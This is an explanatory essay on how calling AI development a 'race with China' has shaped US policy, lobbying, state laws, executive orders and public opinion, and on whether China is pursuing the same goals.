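# Framing AI development as a race with China: effects on the spread of values and on risk

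## What does it mean to call AI development a race with China?

Since 2017, American officials, company executives and commentators have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that the United States must win against China. The federal government's main AI strategy has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Lobbyists use the idea to argue against regulation, senators of both parties have warned of falling behind, and President Trump invoked the race in September 2026 when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down. People who accept this description consider it a plain fact about two rival powers, while critics think it misdescribes the technology and pushes governments and companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

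Race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins and the other loses. Ordinary competition has no such ending. Ford and Toyota have sold cars against each other for decades, and a good year for one doesn't put the other out of business. An arms race is a build-up of military capability in which each side reacts to the other's, though journalists often use "AI arms race" for the whole rivalry, including chatbots. A company or government races when it speeds up, or accepts more risk, to get ahead of a rival. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes the usual mechanism, in which each actor rushes a risky technology into use because, if it holds back, a competitor may collect the benefits of going first. Racing and race framing can occur separately, since two laboratories in San Francisco can race each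 other without considering China, and a senator can speak of a race with China without anybody working faster.

The contest is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Many of the companies that build them hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and some expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, to follow. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, or publish its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. A model whose parameters are published is called open-weight, and anyone in the United States, China or elsewhere can download, run and modify it.

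### From China's 2017 plan to "whoever wins AI wins"

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Because the plan set a deadline and a rank, it was easy to describe as an entry in a race, whether or not Beijing meant it that way. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, concluded that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission urged the government to win what it called a competition of values as well as technology.

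In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, but disclosed little about its methods. Four months later DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that worked in the same way. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), counts this episode against the race framing. It argues that OpenAI showed its competitors what to pursue by demonstrating that the approach worked, so the leader's faster progress also sped up its followers. But the four-month gap can equally be read as evidence that China is close behind and the United States must hurry, and the race framing became official US strategy half a year later.

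The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The three officials compare the effort to the space race and call their document a "roadmap to victory". They justify the race by arguing that the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" will write the rules that the rest of the world follows and gain wide economic and military advantages. (The government's web page for the plan has "security" in place of "military".) The Hill reported at the time that outside observers generally thought the officials were not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it.

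By September 2026, some leaders of AI companies had begun asking to slow down. On September 12, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He put it more starkly on September 29, when he told a White House audience that the race would have a winner and a loser and perhaps no second place. *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reported that remark and also that the White House had just announced an agreement with Beijing on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

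### Where the finish line is

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development has no finish line, because capabilities keep accumulating and rivals keep copying them. They write that the United States could not win in any lasting sense without conquering or disabling China. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the AI policy specialist Verity Harding says that if nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule left for competitors is never to slow down and never to help anyone else speed up.

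Americans who call AI development a race name different finish lines. For some, it is the first AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. Such proposals rest on the premise that the first country to own AGI, or the superintelligence that might grow out of it, would gain a military advantage no rival could undo. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants that premise but argues that, if states also put their own survival first, a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the system, and undermining liberal democracy at home. The premise is disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) presents competing arguments about whether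 AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. On this view, success is measured by what the armed forces have put into service, and a brilliant model that stays in a laboratory counts for little.

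The Action Plan's goal of having the "largest AI ecosystem" sets a third finish line, which makes the race resemble a contest for market share. The White House wants American chips, models and applications to be "the gold standard for AI worldwide". It proposes to export them as a package, usually called the American AI stack, to every country willing to join what it calls America's AI alliance. The winner is the country whose technology most of the world uses, so diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, matters more than who invented it.

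The same policy can look good or bad depending on what the race is for. If it is for worldwide adoption, selling advanced American chips to a data center in the Gulf is a gain, because another country then builds on American hardware. If it is for AGI, the sale deprives American laboratories of computing power that Chinese laboratories might end up using through resale or remote rental. If the race is military, the effect of the sale depends on who uses the chips and what they run on them. Opinion on open-weight models divides along the same lines. The White House favors leading American open models because they could become global standards, which makes sense if the goal is to gain users. If the goal is to be the only country with AGI, publishing the weights of the best American model gives China a copy of it.

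The Action Plan includes all of these contests. Besides exports, it calls for America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world, for regular comparisons of how far American and rival security establishments have adopted AI, and for tighter export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. A government can pursue several of these aims together, but saying only that America must win the race leaves open whether it should sell the chips to China.

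### What the framing is supposed to achieve

The people who use the framing have also stated their goals, so we can judge the framing by them. They want to keep the American lead, the gap between the best American and the best Chinese AI, which analysts measure in months or benchmark points. They also want the rest of the world to adopt American AI, and they want values to spread with the technology. The White House asks for open models "founded on American values" and diplomacy that will "counter authoritarian influence".

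The plan's measures for that last goal, listed under free speech and American values, include deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk, and testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Liberal values, meaning free expression, civil liberties and legal limits on state power, only partly overlap with this list. They are the better standard, because the hope that democratic norms would spread with American technology predates the Trump administration and has supporters in both parties.

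In Ireland, Trump also suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the dangers of AI. Critics expect the reverse, and they began objecting early. The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave the first systematic account of what might go wrong in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a paper dated November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan. They treated the race narrative and an actual competitive race as separate sources of risk. The two main dangers they named were incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what AI researchers could do about these dangers, and looked for other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage collaboration. They were writing about potential risks, with very little history to test them on, and they conceded that the rhetoric reflected real shifts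 in strategy by companies and states.

Later critics have mostly developed particular parts of this argument. Chatham House (2023) said that "race" may be an acceptable term when a government is drafting a strategy, but that it causes problems later, when officials must put ethical safeguards into practice and may skip them if gaining an advantage seems urgent enough. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, envoys for the 2025 Paris AI summit, want to drop the framing altogether. In an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), they call for policy that aims at public benefit instead.

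### Telling the framing apart from the rivalry

The race framing can help or harm only if it changes what people believe, those beliefs change policy, and the policy changes what happens in the world. Senator Ted Cruz used the framing when he announced a hearing in May 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, not to saddle developers with "European style regulations". Suppose that Congress then passes no safety rules and an untested model causes an accident. To blame the framing, one would have to show that it convinced legislators that rules would make America lose its lead, that they would otherwise have voted for rules, and that the rules would have led the company to run a test it skipped. Any of these steps can fail. Some senators oppose regulation regardless of what China does, and some companies test thoroughly because they fear lawsuits.

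The larger difficulty is that the rivalry is real. Chinese companies would be training models, and the Pentagon would be watching them, even if no American called it a race. Rivalry can produce both the talk of a race and the policy, in which case the two will increase together even if the talk has no effect on policy. The change of administration in 2025 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. President Biden had required AI companies to report on safety. Trump rescinded that order on taking office, and Arbel and Tokson treat the idea of a race as central to his turn to deregulation. China was a rival under both presidents, so rivalry alone cannot explain the change. But the party that came to power with Trump had long disliked regulation, and it might have done the same thing under a different slogan.

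Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race framing may be self-fulfilling. When one state invests heavily because it thinks it is in a race, the other sees a threat and responds, and each response becomes further evidence that the race exists. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. If this has happened between Washington and Beijing, the framing has produced some of today's rivalry, and an analyst who subtracts the effect of the rivalry to isolate the effect of the framing will underestimate the latter.

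Survey experiments are less prone to these problems because researchers can give two groups the same facts about China in different words and compare their answers. Cases where politicians invoke the race both for and against a measure, as they can with the chip sale, are also useful, because a slogan that fits either side is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

### How often people use it

The most careful counts of how common the framing is come from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its first study, *Mainframes*, covered more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defense site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The researchers looked for a "competition" frame, which they defined as any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, from "arms race" and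 "Sputnik moment" to "battle for talent". They also sorted each use by whether its purpose was to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticize the frame itself.

The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. Most uses of the frame were explanatory. The Americans who most often used it to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

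*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a broader follow-up, drew on 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. A computer search flagged the competition frame wherever AI appeared within 20 characters of a word such as "rivalry", "battle" or "arms race". It found the frame 1,702 times over the nine years, including 728 times in 2020, or 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles. The frame was still the most common of the four compared, with more than twice as many uses in 2020 as the next most common, which presented AI as an economic gold rush.

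Even 1.3 percent is an uncertain measure of race framing about China. The search counted rivalry between companies as well as between states, and the largest single source was PR Newswire, a press release distributor, with 380 of the 1,702 uses. The search could also undercount, because it missed any article that discusses the race at length without putting the two words within 20 characters of each other. CSET's series ends in 2020, before R1, the Action Plan and Trump's statements about winning. More generally, *Narrative Frames* (Stone 2026) criticizes studies of political metaphor for inconsistent definitions and methods.

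Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. A frame he calls "Journey-Race" was among the four that dominated the sample. Industry speakers used it with the same logic every time, while advocates and academics used many frames without settling on one. The sample does not show whether the race framing has become more common since 2020, but it suggests that a newspaper count is a poor measure of influence, because a phrase found in one of every eighty AI articles may still have considerable influence if the people repeating it run the companies and write the national strategy.

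## What has the race framing changed in American policy and opinion?

Many of the people who talk about a race with China have wanted something from the government. *When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who they are and what they asked for. Lu retold much of it for general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She compares what people said about China with what they stood to gain, using the public record, including newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, submissions to the White House, military contracts and political donations.

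Technology companies have invoked competition with China to argue both against restrictions and for more defense spending. In 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, used a similar warning to press for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The department's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In August 2026, Zuckerberg was still recommending "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." *Superintelligence and the Triple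 Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as a sign that the race narrative has taken hold.

Under President Biden, the race framing served a different agenda. Lu names Eric Schmidt, CSET, the think tank RAND and Dario Amodei among those who seem to have shaped the administration's thinking. People in these circles feared that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips. (Lu discloses that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded CSET and RAND, is also Transformer's main funder.) The investors and companies closest to the Trump White House also appeal to the race, but they want fewer rules at home, and some want to sell American chips widely.

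Scholars also disagree about who started the race framing. Lu gives technology companies the central role. The literature review *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* finds that the framing comes largely from state actors and policy pundits who treat AI as a matter of national security, although it also reports the criticism that the narrative promotes commercial interests. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, named both the technology industry and the defense establishment in its *US China AI Race*. The two are hard to separate. Schmidt had run Google before he chaired the national commission on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who signed the introduction to the Action Plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

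It is harder to establish whether appeals to China change minds than who makes them. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulation change their position once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. In the same article, Hashim says that experienced lobbyists talk about China because it works. He infers this partly from their continuing to do it, which is weak evidence because lobbyists also repeat arguments that fail. Andreessen is in a better position to know, but he has an interest in seeming persuasive.

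Congressional hearings at least show the argument in use. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme that industry representatives often invoked. The theme presented China as an example to avoid as well as a competitor. The chief executive of one AI company agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned against regulations like China's, which associated regulation itself with China. Democrats also used the theme. Senator Chris Coons asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open societies, given that Beijing wants its own AI to reinforce Communist Party values.

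### The fight over state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but it isn't clear that the argument about China had much influence on his decision. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Responsible Statecraft notes that industry advocates had also relied heavily on economic arguments for unrestricted innovation. Newsom had reason to listen to those arguments even without competition from China, because most of the leading American AI companies have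 their headquarters in California.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States could lose the AI arms race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements that year about protecting America's competitive edge. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and give China a chance to surge ahead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Republican governors had objected to losing control over their states' laws, and concern about China evidently did not outweigh their objections.

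The Trump administration kept trying to stop states from setting their own AI rules. Trump signed an executive order against differing state AI laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 his administration proposed a national framework to replace them. *How Did AI Turn Political*, in The Oxford Blue, points out that the framework covers child protection and intellectual property but has none of the protections against critical harm that California and New York had already adopted. Newsom had signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, a year after his veto. New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law.

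These laws are the best evidence that the framing's power is limited. Legislators in three states passed them despite hearing that regulation would give China the lead. Still, California's law requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which is much easier than meeting a legal standard for safety before release. The campaign against SB 1047 may have had a lasting effect on the contents of the later law, but the governor had also objected to SB 1047 on other grounds and would have wanted a different bill anyway.

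Funding to promote this argument has grown since then. In August 2025 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It has raised over $100 million, and one of its stated aims is to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

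The White House invited public comments before writing the Action Plan, and OpenAI submitted its own in March 2025. The company wrote of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It wanted faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by government agencies and looser copyright restrictions on training data so that America could beat China. According to Lu, the submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in support of every policy proposal.

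OpenAI's argument for copyright relief has some merit. A Chinese developer can train a model on pirated novels with little fear of an American court, so a rule that binds only American companies could put them at a disadvantage. But authors and newspapers were also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it would have wanted the same relief if all its competitors had been in California. The company had also invoked competition with China before. Lu cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

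The July 2025 Action Plan covered data centers and government adoption, which OpenAI had also requested. It left out copyright, although OpenAI had tied that request to China just as firmly. The administration already wanted to build and deregulate, so the overlap makes OpenAI look more persuasive than it was.

### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the reasoning behind these campaigns the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that moving a month faster always improves a country's security more than oversight could by reducing risk. Most critics of the race framing dispute the metaphor or argue for cooperation, but Abiri grants that AI raises real security problems and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer.

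He argues that it would do so only if the lead a country gains by moving faster lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and the country that gets ahead without safeguards ends up more secure than it would have been with them.

Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that gave up its safeguards to get ahead would not keep its lead. His evidence on the cost of rules comes mostly from research on environmental regulation. He cites a review in which Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt companies to invent cleaner technologies. Abiri adds that clear rules can speed up investment, since companies hesitate when they don't know what they might be liable for.

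Abiri groups security risks by when they might arrive, as Amodei proposed to the Senate in 2023. In the near term Abiri expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, then wider access to biological weapons, and in the long run AI systems that people can't control. Governments have tools against each of these, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, evaluating models for dangerous abilities and making developers liable for harm. A country that discards these tools exposes its own population first. If its rivals respond by discarding theirs, everyone is less safe, which is what the title of his article refers to.

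The argument about security is the strongest of the three, because it holds even for someone who cares only about the United States. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is just as dangerous to Americans if it was built in America. The argument about cost is weaker. Environmental rules mostly apply to factories and cars that stay in production for years, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months, so a three-month review could use up much of its useful life. Abiri takes the short lead to mean that speed gains little, but a short lead also makes every delay matter more. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival has less time to spare for safety testing than one that is two years ahead.

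Some of Abiri's opponents would also say he has misdescribed them. The American Edge Project complains about uncoordinated state laws, which is compatible with wanting one federal law. But the federal framework of March 2026 contained no protections against catastrophic harm, which makes that defense less convincing.

### The order Trump postponed

In May 2026 Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for stopping an executive order on AI safety. The White House had drafted it after officials and bankers became alarmed at how well AI systems could find software vulnerabilities, especially Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not made widely available. Under the order, developers would have voluntarily given federal agencies their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before public release, so the agencies could look for threats to critical infrastructure and national security systems.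 Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) described these terms, drawing on reports in Politico and the New York Times.

On May 21, a few hours before the ceremony, Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead (Binkley 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press). The remark is unusually direct evidence because the person who made the decision named the race as the reason.

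Four people told Politico that the delay was also partly because executives including Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg would miss the ceremony, according to Exame's *O que explica Trump adiar ordem executiva sobre escrutínio de novas IAs* (2026). The delay was short, and by June 2 Trump had issued an order. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described it as a reversal of the administration's earlier position.

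The worry about China helped to delay the order by less than two weeks. It may also have weakened the order, since the draft allowed up to 90 days of review and the final version allows 30. But the companies had their own reasons to prefer a shorter review, and the White House consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while drafting the order. In September Trump again cited competition with China when he rejected a slowdown that several AI executives had proposed (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). That refusal has lasted longer than the delay to the order.

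Biden's policy is also evidence against the idea that believing in a race leads to deregulation. Axios reporters, whom Lu cites, wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that the officials were calculating every move to keep China from getting ahead. Yet Biden's order on safety reporting used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies share test results before releasing their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that R1 had proved Trump right. But Trump had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign, so R1 could hardly have persuaded him.

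### Sincere belief, and money for chips and research

The Axios report is also some evidence that Biden's officials were sincere, because they seem to have been blunter about China in private than in public, and people who use a slogan cynically tend to drop it in private. Lu accepts that some advocates of the race story are true believers with legitimate concerns. Believers can still be mistaken, or profit from their belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may well believe what he wrote, and someone who did would be expected to make these investments.

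Supporters of the framing can also point to the investment it helped to bring about. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the American AI Initiative, which Trump began in 2019 to promote research, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as part of an effort to strengthen American AI against China. The CHIPS Act provided more than $50 billion for making chips in the United States and for research on them. The need to compete with China helped the act win votes from both parties, but the case for it also rested on the chip shortage caused by the pandemic and American companies' heavy dependence on factories in Taiwan. The 2021 commission on AI had also cited competition with China when it asked for more federal research money.

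The AI Now Institute sees this as a change in what companies want from the race framing, which they had earlier used to fend off antitrust and privacy rules. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the framing as a way for American AI firms to get government patronage. The institute is suspicious of the companies and considers this a harm, but someone who thinks the United States needs its own chip factories will think the framing is working as intended.

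### An experiment from before ChatGPT

Researchers can test the framing's effect on the public more directly than its effect on senators. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did so in a 2018 survey of Americans and published the results in 2019 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. They describe the experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. Zhang and Dafoe then assigned people at random either to a control group or to read one of three short news articles:

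- A nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

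Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was for the United States to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant the United States giving up some of its advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment. The correlation between their two answers was only −0.05, so support for one policy predicted almost nothing about support for the other. The articles did little to change this, except for the one quoting Musk. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent and that its readers were more likely to treat the two policies as incompatible.

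The nationalist article, the closest of the three to today's race framing, had little effect on readers. The experiment can't show whether the framing itself works on the public, because even the control group had just read that an arms race was beginning. It measured only what another message adds once people already have the race in mind.

The Musk result is also somewhat uncertain. The article quoting Hawking carried the same warning of catastrophic war and had little effect, so the warning alone can't explain the difference. The choice of speaker may have mattered, or the appeal to humanity may have softened the message. The survey tested three articles on two policies, and one of the six effects could stand out by chance. It also predates ChatGPT, the chip export controls and Musk's career in politics, so the same article might get a very different response now.

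### What Americans say they want

Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to rate each country's AI research against that of other industrialized countries. Ten percent said American research was the best and 7 percent said the same of China's, but 45 percent rated China's above average, compared with 36 percent for America's. Eight years later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026) found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The two surveys worded the question differently, so they don't measure a trend. In both, though, respondents tended to rank China higher, while by 2026 the president was telling Americans that their country was ahead of everybody.

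Pew also asked how much American leadership matters, as did RAND in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll in which the firm Change Research instead made voters choose between leadership and stricter rules.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
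| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US leads the world in AI? | 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Swartz, for Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority preferred stricter rules |

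Most of the difference between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent probably comes from the answer options, not from a collapse in support within a year. On RAND's scale, a person who thinks American leadership matters slightly more than not can choose 6 and be counted in the 72 percent. The same person would probably answer "somewhat important" to Pew, whose figure rises to 77 percent when those answers are included.

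RAND's researchers concluded that the public agrees with the administration that winning the race should be a top national priority, but their survey questions don't fully support this. They asked how important American leadership was and how concerned people would be if China led, without comparing either to other goals, so respondents could call leadership important without ranking it above anything else. Respondents who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China leading, which suggests that the two answers have different sources. The researchers infer that worry about Chinese leadership reflects general attitudes to China more than fears about AI.

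Most voters polled by Change Research wanted AI regulation even when the question mentioned that China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey by the firm, in March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Voters can consistently hold both views, just as participants in the 2018 experiment supported both military investment and cooperation. They have to rank them only when a pollster or a bill presents them as a trade-off.

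The choices pollsters offer can also favor caution. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between two approaches, and TIME published the results. One was "a careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and the other was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of Democrats and three quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. The question mentioned terrorists in only one option and nothing comparable in the other, so a large majority was to be expected. Change Research's result is more informative because its question described the possible downside of regulation in the terms that opponents of regulation use.

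Support for American leadership also varies by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called it extremely or very important, against 34 percent of Democrats, and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30. A Republican senator who warns about China is therefore speaking to voters who mostly share the concern. But when Change Research asked those voters to choose, more supported stricter rules than opposed them, so a senator who cites China to block a safety law is opposing what many of them want.

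## Is China racing for the same goal, and does American talk push it to?

People who warn about losing to China assume that China is trying to win the same contest. In the strongest version of this view, Beijing wants to reach AGI first, move on to superintelligence and dominate other countries permanently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of the race narrative, disputes this in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also worries that Americans could make it true by acting on it.

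### What Beijing has planned

China's main national AI program is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025. Yi-Ling Liu notes in Transformer that its text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The program resembles Internet+, a 2015 effort to bring online services into existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that the State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 it wants a full "AI economy". These targets measure use, so China could meet all of them with models a year behind the best American ones.

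The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI but commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing hasn't settled on an approach. The Chinese term is also vaguer than the English one. Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School explains in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that *tongyong*, the word for "general", suggests something in wide use, so an official who writes it may mean a tool for every industry. Translation can't explain everything, though. The Politburo, which makes the Communist Party's major policy decisions, had already called for attention to the development of general AI in April 2023, and many people in China also use the English terms.

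China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that thinks of AI this way cares how widely its industries can use it and has little reason to care who develops it first.

The government's actions mostly fit this picture. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together, and China has too few of them. A state determined to reach AGI first would probably pool its chips in one project, but Liu finds no concerted move to do so. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that they see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is near. But Washington hasn't taken control of American companies' chips either, so the absence of a state project doesn't by itself distinguish China from the United States.

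Chinese companies also spend far less. Zhipu, one of the country's best-known developers, has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an overview on an investors' website, cites Goldman Sachs projections for AI infrastructure and related spending in 2026. These total about $764 billion for five large American companies and $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

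Low spending reflects a country's constraints as well as its goals. Chinese companies have less capital and can't legally buy the best American chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for laboratories in that position. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan likewise writes that Chinese developers chose other goals because of both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. China's emphasis on applications may therefore be partly a response to scarcity, and it might choose differently if it had plenty of chips.

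### Signs of a Chinese race

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. These companies make most of the Chinese models that Americans worry about, so whatever Beijing intends, part of the Chinese industry is pursuing the same goal as OpenAI.

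The large Chinese companies' budgets are also growing quickly. According to OhmyNews, ByteDance has arranged a $29.6 billion loan as it raises its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. Alibaba is selling HK$80 billion in new shares to pay for AI infrastructure, and Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176 percent higher than a year earlier. Some estimates that Heffernan collects show spending growing by more than 80 percent a year at the large Chinese companies and by roughly 76 percent at the American ones. At those rates China would take decades to close the gap, but it is still competing. The same money can pay for either goal, since a company needs data centers to serve hundreds of millions of users whether or not it hopes to build AGI.

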